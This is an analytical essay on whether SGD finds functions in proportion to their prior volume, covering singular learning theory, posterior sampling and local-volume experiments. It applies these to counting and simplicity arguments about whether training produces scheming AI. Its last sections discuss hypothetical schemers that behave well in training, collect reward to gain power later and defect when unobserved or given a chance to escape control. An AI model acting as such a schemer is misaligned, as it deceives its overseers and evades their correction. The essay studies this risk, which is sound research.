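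Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a simple example with two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The loss a² + b² is zero only at the origin, and the weights with a loss below one millionth cover an area of about 0.000003. The loss a²b² is the squared error of the model f(x) = abx at x = 1 when the true function is zero. It is zero along both axes, and the area with a loss below one millionth is about 0.03, ten thousand times as large.

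In general, let V(ε) be the prior volume of the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1} .$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2 and m = 1, but a singular solution can have a much smaller λ. For a²b², λ is 1/2, compared with 1 for a two-dimensional bowl, and m is 2. The local learning coefficient is the same exponent measured around one particular solution.

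Unused hidden units lower λ because of the same redundancy that Buzaglo and colleagues used to count copies of a small network inside a large one.

Watanabe proved that with n training examples, the share of the posterior near a solution that fits the truth exactly is proportional to n^(−λ), up to constants and powers of log n. With 10,000 examples, such a solution with λ = 5 gets about 10^20 times as much weight as one with λ = 10, ignoring those factors. The expected error of the Bayesian prediction, measured as a divergence from the true probabilities, is about λ/n, so the posterior gives the most weight to the solutions that generalise best by this measure.

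The theorem assumes that n is large, that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities, and that the loss is analytic, which excludes ReLU networks in general. The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens, so it is different from the volume P(f). At any fixed tolerance, the constant c could matter more than λ.

Most importantly, the theorem is about Bayesian inference rather than SGD. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) listed the relationship between SGD and the posterior as an open problem, and Levine still describes it as open six years later.

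### SGD as diffusion through a porous material

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025; ICLR 2026) attempts to connect the two by modeling the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material such as soil, with regions of low loss as the pores. In ordinary diffusion, a particle moves a distance proportional to the square root of time. In the paper's experiments, networks late in training moved more slowly than that, as particles do when dead ends and narrow channels hold them up.

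Their model has one exponent for the amount of space available and another for how quickly SGD spreads through it. The first is the local learning coefficient λ. The second, the spectral dimension d_s, comes from fitting the distance that the weights travel over time. Together they give an effective diffusion coefficient D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s), where ξ is the length scale over which one averages out the small details of the landscape. If D is constant within a region and the weights reach a steady state there, their density is

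$$p_s(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/D} ,$$

where L is the average training loss and the learning rate is absorbed into the units. The likelihood of n examples is e^(−nL), so this density is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(nD). Statisticians call such a distribution tempered. Raising it to the power nD and multiplying by a prior gives back the Bayesian posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret D as a correction for accessibility: SGD concentrates in some places more than the posterior does because it can't reasonably reach others.

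This formula gives equal density to weights with equal loss in the same region, which is sampling by volume. But it applies to each region separately, so it doesn't determine how often SGD reaches one region rather than another. The experiments on P_SGD are mostly about those relative frequencies.

The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, a bounded space of weights and noise that one number can describe. The last assumption is the hardest to accept. To justify it, the paper proves that the difference between SGD's noise and uniform noise becomes arbitrarily small as the learning rate falls or the batch size grows. But the noise shrinks at the same rate, so it stays just as uneven relative to its size. The paper also argues, in the same appendix as this proof, that late in training the noise is confined to a few directions.

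Hennick and De Baerdemacker also assume a steady state, which they qualify with "if it exists" in their conference abstract. They say their result explains the match found by Mingard and colleagues, but those runs stopped at the first perfect fit, so a theory of the steady state doesn't really apply to them.

To test the theory, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs on 512 points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. They repeated the training from 500 random starts. They approximated the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds uniform noise to SGD's steps, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD's solutions fell in one cluster more often than the posterior's samples did. After the correction, the two distributions over clusters were almost identical, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.009.

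This number is weaker support than it appears. They chose ξ by checking how well different values made the theory fit the SGD runs. They also started the posterior sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and learning coefficient, so it had little chance of reaching regions that SGD had missed. The theory doesn't cover Adam, whose spectral dimension can change during training.

### Drifting towards wider valleys

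*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, August 2026) studies how a network's weights move under uniform noise once the network fits its data perfectly. It analyses the Langevin equation when the pull towards zero loss is very strong, as it is at small learning rates. The weights then stay close to the set of perfect fits but can move along it.

For example, the loss a⁴b² is zero on both axes. Near the a-axis, the loss stays below ε when |b| < √ε/a², so the valley along this axis gets wider towards the origin. Random motion tends to carry the weights towards the wider part because there is more room there. In the limit, the drift is −2/a, which is strong enough to bring the weights to the origin, where they switch to the b-axis and never leave it. The learning coefficient is 1/2 on the a-axis and 1/4 on the b-axis, so the weights have moved to the more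 singular solutions, which have more volume around them.

Larsson's general result suggests that the same thing happens for any analytic loss. The weights pass through sets of solutions with more and more nearby volume, until they reach the most singular set they can get to without leaving zero loss. That may not be the most singular set overall, which is where the posterior would concentrate. So the starting point can still affect where the weights end up, even after unlimited time.

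This mechanism could lead training to favour large volumes after the first fit, but the proof is incomplete even under its own assumptions. It identifies a candidate for the limiting motion without showing that the process converges to it, and it leaves open how to join the motion on one set to the motion on the next. It also requires uniform noise and an analytic loss, so it doesn't cover ordinary SGD noise or ReLU networks. The drift is also slow, since one unit of time in Larsson's scaling takes about 1/η² training steps at learning rate η, or a million steps if η is 0.001.

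### Sampling the posterior of a finite network

A more direct approach is to sample the posterior of a practical network and compare it with SGD. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues did this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the surface C(θ). HMC gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. Given unlimited time, the accepted points follow the posterior exactly.

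The main test used a 20-layer ResNet with smooth activation functions and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images from all ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each using the whole training set. Three separate chains each produced 240 samples, not counting the first 50, which were discarded. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes of SGD through the data and was spread over 512 specialised chips. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) still described it as the largest experiment of its kind.

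The table compares HMC's predictions with those of SGD. Agreement is the share of test images that a method labels the same way as HMC. HMC's own agreement figure compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, averaged over samples | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
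| Average of 50 networks trained separately | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |

The HMC figures are for the combined prediction of many networks, so they should be compared with the average of 50 trained networks. On ordinary test images the two are close, though the trained networks' predictions match HMC's less often than those of separate HMC chains match each other. This suggests that training roughly follows the posterior at finite width on a fairly hard problem. But quite different distributions over functions can have similar averages, so comparing averages is a coarser test than counting functions. The Gaussian prior also had the same fixed variance for all the weights, instead of matching SGD's initialization distribution.

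The result conflicts with *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), in which Wenzel and colleagues reported that the posterior predicted worse than SGD-trained networks. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of that deficit to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images and is hard to reconcile with Bayes' theorem. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel's code, the deficit disappeared.

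Lucius Bushnaq doubts that the sampler covered the posterior at all. His post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* focuses on R̂, a standard check that compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. Values near 1 suggest that the chains explore the same distribution. About 91 percent of the values for predictions on CIFAR-10 were below 1.1. Most values for the weights were also small, but some were very large. Bushnaq argues that the values for the weights are the ones that matter, because volume is a property of weight space. Chains that move between valleys too readily could give similar predictions while spending too little time in the largest valleys, which contain the simplest functions.

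Part of his case rests on misreading the paper as finding that HMC generalises worse than SGD. He considers this implausible because Bayesian updating should be at least as good. In fact, HMC beat SGD on ordinary test images, as he would expect, and did worse only on the corrupted images. Those come from a different distribution than the training data, so Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee that HMC will do at least as well on them.

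His point about the weights is better but not decisive. Two chains that started near different orderings of the same hidden units could disagree badly in weight space and still sample functions in the right proportions. On the other hand, chains that agree in their predictions could all have missed the same large region. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no check can rule this out. A useful test would be to run HMC on a problem small enough for guess and check to give the right answer.

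## Whether the results hold beyond small classifiers

Guess and check samples the posterior exactly for any network, but the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with the size of the training set. If random networks labelled images by coin flip, matching 32 binary labels would take about 4.3 billion guesses, or 72 minutes on a computer that tests a million networks per second. Matching 64 labels would take the same computer about 585,000 years. With ten classes, even 10 labels would take 10 billion guesses. Real networks fit easy data more often than coin flips do, which is how Peleg and Hein were able to use the method on 128 images of 0s and 7s. The random walks that estimate the density of states can handle larger training sets, but so far only up to a few thousand examples.

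Mingard and colleagues avoided guessing by using a Gaussian process, so they could train on 10,000 images. But the size of the test set limited them, because they needed the same function to turn up in many training runs, and a function's probability falls exponentially with the number of test images. If a function has a probability of one in a thousand on 100 test images, and errors on different images are independent, the corresponding function on 200 similar images has a probability of about one in a million. Doubling the test set therefore roughly squares the number of runs needed to see the same function twice. Even if one function came up in half of all runs on 100 images, its counterpart on the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images would have a probability of about 2^-100, or 10^-30, and in practice no two runs would produce the same function.

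Mingard and colleagues suggest getting around this by multiplying the probabilities from several small test sets to estimate the probability on a large one, but small mismatches compound. If SGD finds a function 10 percent more often than the posterior predicts on each set of 100 images, the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 14,000 on 10,000 images. How well SGD matches the posterior therefore depends partly on how many inputs are used to tell functions apart.

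Each of these samples also requires a complete training run. Collecting them takes little compute for a network with two hidden layers but is infeasible for a large language model. Researchers studying larger networks have mostly measured one trained network at a time instead.

### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate local volume, the prior probability of the region around a trained network where its predictions barely change. They pick a random direction u in weight space and move along it until the predictions have changed by a set amount. The distance travelled is the radius r(u). For a network with n weights, the volume of the region is

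$$\text{vol} = \frac{|\mathbb{S}^{n-1}|}{n}\;\mathbb{E}_u\big[r(u)^n\big] ,$$

where |S^(n−1)| is the surface area of a unit sphere in n dimensions and the expectation averages over directions. To get a probability instead of a geometric volume, they integrate the density of the initial distribution along each direction. This also keeps the answer finite when some weights have no effect on the predictions, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every test image.

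The KL divergence measures the change in predictions. It is zero when two networks assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. The usual cutoff is 0.01 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). This measure requires neither labels nor a perfect fit, so it works for language models as well as classifiers.

The power n makes the average very hard to estimate. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction with a one percent longer radius adds about 10^14,700 times as much to the average. A few rare directions can therefore contain nearly all the volume, and a sample of a hundred or a thousand directions will miss them. For example, suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions extends 1 unit from its centre along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, but its radius in almost every random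 direction is about 1.4, so a typical estimate of the volume is too small by a factor of about 10^850.

When the estimates are wrong, they are nearly always too low. An estimate has at most a one in 10^m chance of being m orders of magnitude too high, so Scherlis and Belrose treat their estimates as lower bounds on the volume. To raise the bound, they sample flatter directions more often and correct for the oversampling. For large networks, they find these directions using the running average of each weight's squared gradient that Adam already keeps.

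Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to a small digit classifier with 4,810 weights, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt with 3.4 million weights, and the language model Pythia 31M. For Pythia, they checked the predictions on 20 texts totaling 10,926 tokens. Their estimate for Pythia, one in 10 to the power of 360 million, is nearly 12 powers of ten, or about 39 bits, per weight. Computers usually store a weight in 16 or 32 bits, so either many of the trained weights lie far out in the tails of the initial distribution or the estimate is still much too low. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

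### Networks trained to generalise badly

Scherlis and Belrose's most relevant test of the volume hypothesis compares an ordinary ConvNeXt with a "poisoned" one, both trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoned network's loss included an extra term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. It still reached a low training loss but generalised worse. At the end of training it had the smaller local volume, whether or not the estimation method favoured flat directions. The difference also appeared when they measured the volume on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike.

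For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation images and the poison images diverged. They attribute this to the extra term, which they say only slowed learning at first, and local volume tends to shrink as a network learns more. Pythia's volume also shrank during training. A large local volume can therefore mean that a network has found a simple solution or just that it hasn't learned much yet, so comparisons make sense only between networks with similar training loss.

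The volume hypothesis predicts the final result, but the result is limited evidence for it. A network that has to fit the training data and also get a particular set of images wrong has more to encode, so one would expect it to be more complex and its region to be smaller. The comparison doesn't measure how often ordinary training would have found the bad network.

Fan and colleagues got similar results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set. These examples made the regions noticeably smaller even when they amounted to about 3 percent of the original data, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10.

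### Sharp minima and the amount of data

Fan and colleagues also studied good networks that training fails to find. A fully connected network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images gets 97.7 percent of test images right, while one trained on 60 images gets 67.5 percent. The better network also fits those 60 images, so training on them could produce it, but never does.

To answer this, they used 500 random directions to measure the region around each network where the average loss on the small training set stays below 0.1. The region was much smaller around the better network. The better network is therefore a sharp minimum, meaning that the loss rises quickly as the weights move away from it, while the worse network is a flat one.

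Adding training data changes which regions are largest. As Fan and colleagues added training images, nearly all the regions shrank, but those around networks trained on fewer images shrank fastest and disappeared once the loss on the new images exceeded the threshold. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar image collections, the largest region at each dataset size was the one around the network trained on that amount of data. On this account, extra data helps by eliminating large regions of poor solutions, so the previously sharp minima become the largest ones remaining.

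For these image tasks, the longest radius r_max in the sample fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples D:

$$r_{\max} \propto D^{\alpha} .$$

The exponent α was about −0.18 for a fully connected network on MNIST and −0.34 on CIFAR-10. At −0.18, a thousand times as much data shrinks the radius by a factor of about 3.6. The volume depends on the radius to the power n, so even for a network with 10,000 weights, it would shrink by about 5,500 orders of magnitude.

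These experiments support the idea that training tends to find large regions, but the choice of networks makes that result more likely. A network trained on 60,000 images has to satisfy many more constraints than one trained on 60, so its smaller region isn't surprising. The comparison also includes only networks produced by training. It leaves out networks that fit the 60 images but that no optimiser would find, including typical networks from guess and check.

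Among networks trained on the same data, those in larger regions generalised better, which is the reverse of the pattern across data sizes. Smaller batches and sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the worst loss near the current weights, both gave larger regions and higher test accuracy. Local volume alone therefore doesn't predict test accuracy, because the relationship depends on why one region is larger than another. Fan and colleagues say it is unknown whether language models show a similar pattern.

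### Why local volume can't replace the original test

Local measurements have now been made on much larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, at 154 points in training. They shifted the weights of one component at a time, staying where the predictions hardly changed, and measured how quickly the predictions drifted. From this they estimated learning coefficients, which roughly count the directions the predictions constrain. They compared the estimates with the effect of removing each component, using the task of completing strings of nested brackets. They cite earlier estimates for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and for another model with 9 billion. All these methods sample weights near the trained ones, so they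 don't estimate how often random weights would compute the model's function.

A function's total volume is the sum over all the regions of parameter space that compute it, but a local method measures only one. Reordering the units in a hidden layer produces some of the other regions. A layer with 1,024 different units has about 10^2,640 orderings, each with its own copy of the region, but any other function that uses 1,024 different units has just as many copies, so they cancel when one compares two functions. However, a network may also be able to compute one function in many ways that differ by more than the order of the units, and another in only a few, and nobody knows how to count these ways in a large network.

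In grokking, the volume of a single region could be a misleading guide to total volume. Fan and colleagues trained a small network on arithmetic modulo 97 and found that its local volume steadily shrank as it went from memorising to generalising. But in the small transformer that Zhang, Shang and colleagues studied, generalising networks took up far more total volume than memorising ones. The two groups used different networks and moduli, but both results could hold for the same network if it had enough small generalising regions. In that case, someone who measured only local volumes would wrongly expect random sampling to favour memorisation.

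Local volume also says nothing about how often training ends in a region. Scherlis and Belrose make this explicit with a formula for two regions of low loss, A and B:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)} = \log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log\frac{\bar f(A)}{\bar f(B)} .$$

Here Pr is the probability that training ends in a region, μ₀ is the region's probability under the initial distribution, and f̄ is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the density of networks there. Local volume is an estimate of μ₀, but the volume hypothesis is a claim about f̄. The strong form of the hypothesis is that f̄ is the same for any two regions with equal loss. Scherlis and Belrose propose a weaker form, in which differences in f̄ matter less than differences in μ₀. Even the weaker form fails for functions 01 and 00 of the two-weight unit. They have equal volumes, so the threefold difference in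 how often gradient descent finds them comes entirely from f̄.

They suggest measuring a different region, which contains all the starting weights near the original start from which training leads to the same final behaviour. The prior probability of those starting points is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, so this would be a direct test. They leave this test to future work, and it would face the same problem of counting separate regions.

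### What changes in a language model

The definitions of P(f) and P_SGD(f|S) in the classifier experiments rely on binary labels, a perfect fit to the training data and random initialization. None of these applies straightforwardly to a large language model.

A language model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens. If f is the exact list of probabilities, P(f) is practically zero for every f, and no two training runs find the same one. P(f) and P_SGD(f|S) become meaningful if f is instead defined as the most likely next token in each of 100 fixed contexts. But with 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible functions, compared with 10^30 for a binary classifier on 100 inputs, so training runs would rarely find the same function unless the next tokens were very easy to predict.

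P(f) could also be replaced by the probability that random weights land in a region like those Scherlis and Belrose use, where predictions are within 0.01 nats of a reference model's. P_SGD(f|S) would then become the probability that training ends in that region. Such regions can overlap, so their probabilities need not add up to 1, and the results would depend on the cutoff. A coarser grouping, such as by models' answers to ten yes-or-no questions, would make counting much easier, but two models with the same ten answers could differ in almost everything else.

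The same words can have different continuations, so no model predicts every next token in its training text. P(f) is unaffected, but P(S) is zero and the formula for P_B(f|S) becomes zero divided by zero. P_SGD(f|S) is also undefined, because Mingard and colleagues discard runs that never reach zero training error, which here would be every run. The natural replacement for P_B is the softer posterior, whose density is proportional to the prior times e^(−L), where L is the total loss on the training text. P_SGD would become the distribution over functions after a fixed amount of training or at a fixed loss.

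The softer posterior is sensitive to tiny differences in fit. With 100 billion tokens of training text, lowering the average loss by 0.001 nats per token multiplies the density by about 10 to the power of 43 million. Two runs would need almost exactly the same loss before anyone could separate the effect of volume from that of a slightly better fit.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, usually goes through most of its data only once or a few times. This does not change P(f) or the softer posterior, since neither depends on how training proceeds. P_SGD remains meaningful, but its definition has to average over the order of the text and specify a stopping point, because a run typically ends when the data or the computing budget runs out.

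When a language model is trained in a single pass over its data, nearly every batch is new to it, so a low training loss implies a low loss on similar text. This largely removes the generalisation problem that motivated the classifier experiments. It is still unclear how models with equal loss differ on inputs unlike their training text, so tests should define the function f on those inputs.

After pretraining, developers train the model further, for example to follow instructions. P_SGD is well defined for this stage if θ_0 is the pretrained network. It is also easier to measure than for pretraining, because researchers can repeat the later stage many times from the same network. P(f) still exists, but it is the wrong prior here because training doesn't start from random weights.

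A Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights could replace the random initialisation distribution, but someone would have to choose its width. If it is very narrow, nearly every draw behaves like the pretrained model. Draws from a very wide Gaussian lose what the model learned. Random initialisation doesn't have this problem because the training method specifies the distribution.

The posterior from pretraining could also serve as the prior for the next stage of training. By Bayes' theorem, the result would be the same as conditioning on both data sets together, so their order wouldn't matter. But real training depends on the order and can overwrite what the model learned earlier. The next stage also starts from one pretrained network, which may be unusual among those in the posterior.

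In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's own outputs determine what it learns from, so there is no fixed training set S. P_SGD(f|S) would have to be redefined as the probability of f given the whole training procedure, and P_B(f|S) has no obvious replacement.

### Would the match fail only at scale?

Someone who believes that SGD roughly follows prior volume can argue that we should assume by default that it does so in large models too, since no known mechanism would preserve the match on small and medium-sized problems but break it on large ones. Batch noise is an unlikely candidate, because gradient descent without it generalises about as well. It would also be odd if the architecture supplied most of the bias up to some size and the optimiser supplied most of it beyond that.

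No known mechanism guarantees that SGD samples functions in proportion to their prior volume in large networks, and not all the small experiments show that it does. The small experiments also show no consistent trend to extrapolate. In the matrix factorisations that Alexander and colleagues studied, random networks that fit the data did worse as width increased and better as depth increased. In Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, SGD's advantage over guessing grew with width. Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient training mostly shrank, in percentage points, as they added data. Large language models have more width, depth and data than any of these networks, and no experiment has varied all three together.

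The optimiser is another reason for doubt. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam partly undo the bias of the parameter-function map. They start from natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much the function changes instead of how far the weights move. Simple functions have no extra volume under this measure, so a method that behaves more like natural gradient descent should be less biased towards them. Developers usually train language models with AdamW or a similar method. However, the argument is speculative, and on MNIST the functions that Adam found most often were still those with high posterior probability.

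The hardest disagreement is about feature learning. A trained network might develop a single unit that responds to cars, while a very wide random network would need a weighted sum of a huge number of random features to detect them. The two networks could agree on every training image but differ on new ones. Large models seem to depend heavily on such learned features.

A defender can answer that random sampling doesn't rule out learned features. A narrow network with random hidden layers usually can't fit a hard data set, whatever its last-layer weights are. Guess and check would therefore keep only the rare networks whose hidden layers happen to compute useful features. On this view, features let a narrow network fit the data but don't change which functions are likely.

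This answer shows that feature learning and sampling by volume are compatible, but not that SGD finds the same features as random sampling, or in the same proportions. Testing this would require comparing SGD with reliable posterior samples from a narrow network on a hard task. Guess and check is far too slow for that, and no faster sampler is guaranteed to find all the large regions.

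## What the tests would show about which goals training selects

People who study scheming have taken an interest in these experiments because of an argument about the goals of future AI systems. It has four premises:

1. Several different goals, including goals that would motivate scheming, would lead a capable model to behave in the same way during training.
2. Among functions that do equally well in training, SGD finds each about as often as its prior volume would predict.
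3. Simpler functions have more volume.
4. A schemer's goal can be simpler than the goal its developers intended.

If all four premises are true, and nothing else favours the intended goal, training is more likely to produce a schemer. The experiments bear on premise 2 and partly on premise 3. Premises 1 and 4 are about goals, which a classifier of handwritten digits doesn't have.

### Counting goals

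In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers a model that pursues goals coherently, understands how its developers are training it, and gets high reward. Suppose the reward is for collecting gold coins. The model might want gold coins within the episode, which is roughly the stretch of time that training pushes it to care about. It might want something that nearly always comes with gold coins, or the reward itself. Or it might be a schemer that wants paperclips for all time and collects coins now to gain power later. Only the schemer's goal is largely unconstrained, because a schemer that wanted staples or happiness would collect coins for the same reason.

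*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, gives the general form of the inference people draw from this: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith calls the direct inference from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" the strict counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it. The argument treats all models with high reward as equally likely, but SGD may be more likely to produce some kinds than others. Similarly, someone who prefers Mexican food may well eat at a Mexican restaurant even in a town with ten times as many Chinese ones.

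He also points out that a large imbalance may be easy to overcome. If schemers' goals outnumber the others by 2^100 to one, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, then a non-schemer's advantage has to justify only about 100 extra steps. A very large training run may have more than a million.

Carlsmith is more persuaded by what he calls the hazy counting argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and informal. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a model somewhat better than humans, trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks, but that figure also reflects arguments about the path training takes.

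### A counting argument for overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects both versions because the same reasoning predicts that neural networks can't generalise. Its example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so almost every function that fits the 992 problems gets nearly all the others wrong. Counting functions therefore predicts massive overfitting, but real networks generalise.

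Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Scheming gets a probability of one half if the options are "schemer" and "not a schemer", but nearly 1 if every goal is a separate option. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

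Functions that fit the same data differ hugely in volume, which supports the objection to counting functions. But using volume also avoids the problem with indifference. The distribution of the initial weights determines each function's volume, and the volume of a group of functions is the sum of its members' volumes, so dividing "schemer" into a thousand goals or a million doesn't change the total.

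Several replies to the essay make this kind of repair, including comments by the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. They argued that the counting argument should count settings of a network's weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this count doesn't predict overfitting. People on both sides agreed that nobody understands the weight space of large models well enough to carry out the count for schemers.

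Defenders of the hazy argument replied instead that, before seeing any evidence, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability. The fact that networks rarely overfit badly shows that SGD has a helpful bias in that case, but it doesn't show that the same bias works against schemers. If the bias is towards simplicity, it could favour them. The logic seems right to me, and it shifts the question from counting to premises 3 and 4.

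### Random bits in the goal

Steven Byrnes, another commenter on the essay, argues that the counting argument and the simplicity argument make the same point. In the counting version, the list "the goal is aardvark, the goal is abacus…" is much longer than the list whose only entry is "the goal is helpfulness". In the simplicity version, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and any random bits that follow it can serve as the goal.

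Suppose that a model stores its goal in 50 bits, that one setting of those bits gives the intended goal, and that nearly all the others give goals that motivate scheming. Schemers then have about 2^50 times the volume of the intended goal. We can get this ratio by counting settings, or by noting that the intended goal fixes all 50 bits while being a schemer of some kind fixes almost none. Multiplying the two results would count the same difference twice.

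The example assumes that the model keeps its goal in a separate slot and plans equally well whatever the slot contains. Belrose and Pope think this is unlikely. A planner that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one, and it can't take shortcuts suited to a particular task. They expect training to produce a collection of habits triggered by context, which people may or may not describe as a goal. If they are right, random bits would more often make a model incompetent than give it a new goal to pursue competently.

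### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

Carlsmith tries to estimate the size of the advantage in premise 4. He starts from a toy analysis by Hubinger, in which a model's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its world model, planning procedure and goal, and only the goal differs between schemers and other models.

A concept such as honesty can't take up much of a large model. If one percent of a trillion parameters stores 10,000 such concepts, each takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. A schemer can't save even this much, because it needs the same concepts to do well in training. It can save only on the parameters that specify which concept is its goal. An efficient code can specify one of 2^50 concepts in at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

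Carlsmith concludes that the advantage may be very small. That conclusion makes sense if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for earning more reward, the explanation he finds most compelling. But if SGD samples by volume, 50 bits is a lot, because with a = 1 it changes the bound on volume by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15.

Every other difference between the models matters just as much. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and watch for a chance to defect. If this takes 60 extra bits, the schemer is 10 bits more complex overall, even though its goal is 50 bits simpler. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantages of the extra reasoning outweigh the advantages of a simpler goal.

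Belrose and Pope add that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Random ReLU networks do have such a bias on simple numerical inputs. No one knows whether it extends to a cue as abstract as "nobody is watching".

They also parody the simplicity argument by claiming that a network that fits its training data and outputs a constant everywhere else is simpler than one that generalises. But such a network must distinguish its training inputs from all others, which probably takes more bits than applying one rule throughout. It is less clear whether a schemer would also need extra bits, because it pursues the same goal throughout, even though its behaviour changes when an opportunity arises.

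Premise 3 is also weaker than it looks. A goal's complexity sets only an upper limit on its volume, so a goal that is easy to state might still have very little volume.

Another problem is the content of the goals the argument predicts. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a process that always chose the simplest one would produce hydrogen maximisers even when training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. Sampling by volume makes the milder prediction of a mix of goals, because complex goals are more numerous and can together have as much volume as the simplest one. Many of the goals in that mix could still have little connection with what the model did in training.

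### Two goals that count as one function

The evidence for premise 2 concerns functions that Mingard and colleagues define by their labels on ordinary test inputs. By that definition, a schemer and an honest model that agree on all those inputs are the same function. If E is the set of test inputs, the measured posterior probability is a sum:

$$P_B(f|S) = \sum_{g\,:\,g|_E = f} P_B(g|S) .$$

Here g is a function on a larger set of inputs that includes situations where a schemer would defect. The sum covers every g that agrees with f on E. An experiment that uses only E measures the total but can't show how it divides between honest models and schemers.

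For example, suppose that f has a probability of 50 percent under both the posterior and SGD. Honest models account for 40 percentage points of this under the posterior and schemers for 10, while under SGD honest models account for 10 and schemers for 40. The experiment would show a perfect match, even though the odds of a schemer, given f, are 16 times higher under SGD.

The test inputs have to include situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour, such as a believable opportunity to escape human control, so adding more inputs of the same kind as before wouldn't help. The situations also have to be convincing, because a schemer would behave well on any test it recognised. Belrose and Pope note that a goal can't change without changing behaviour in some possible situation, so functions defined on enough inputs would distinguish goals in principle.

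Models with the same goal can also compute different functions, for instance by wording their answers differently. A goal therefore corresponds to a large group of functions, so the relevant comparison is between the total volumes of these groups.

### Differences of a few bits

On handwritten digits, the probability that SGD found a function typically differed from the function's posterior probability by less than a factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). If researchers tested inputs that separate goals and SGD matched the posterior as closely, then with a = 1, any difference in complexity between two functions smaller than 3.3 bits would lie within the scatter. If SGD favoured one function tenfold and disfavoured the other tenfold, their odds would change by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits.

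For example, if there were one honest function and 1,000 schemer functions, each Δ bits more complex than the honest one, and all 1,001 functions lay on the upper bound, the schemers' total volume would be 1,000 × 2^(−aΔ) times the honest function's.

| Extra complexity of each schemer | Relative volume if a = 1 | Relative volume if a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 3.9 | 11.8 |
| 10 bits | 0.98 | 3.9 |
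| 12 bits | 0.24 | 1.3 |

With a = 1, schemers are about four times as likely as the honest function at 8 bits of extra complexity and about a quarter as likely at 12. With a = 0.8, they are more likely in every row. Nobody has measured the number of schemer functions or their extra complexity, and estimates of a are rough at best, even for small networks.

If SGD favored or disfavored functions by a factor of ten relative to their prior volume, the result for a = 1 could reverse at both 8 and 12 bits. Independent errors would partly cancel across the 1,000 schemers, but the error for the single honest function would remain. A bias that affected all the schemers in the same way wouldn't cancel at all.

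Even the disagreement between the published estimates is small on this scale. Carlsmith's 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, and Belrose and Pope's 0.1 percent is odds of 1 to 999. The odds differ by a factor of 333, or 8.4 bits. The two estimates rest on different conditions and neither was calculated from volume, but it would not be surprising if a guess about complexity were off by this much.

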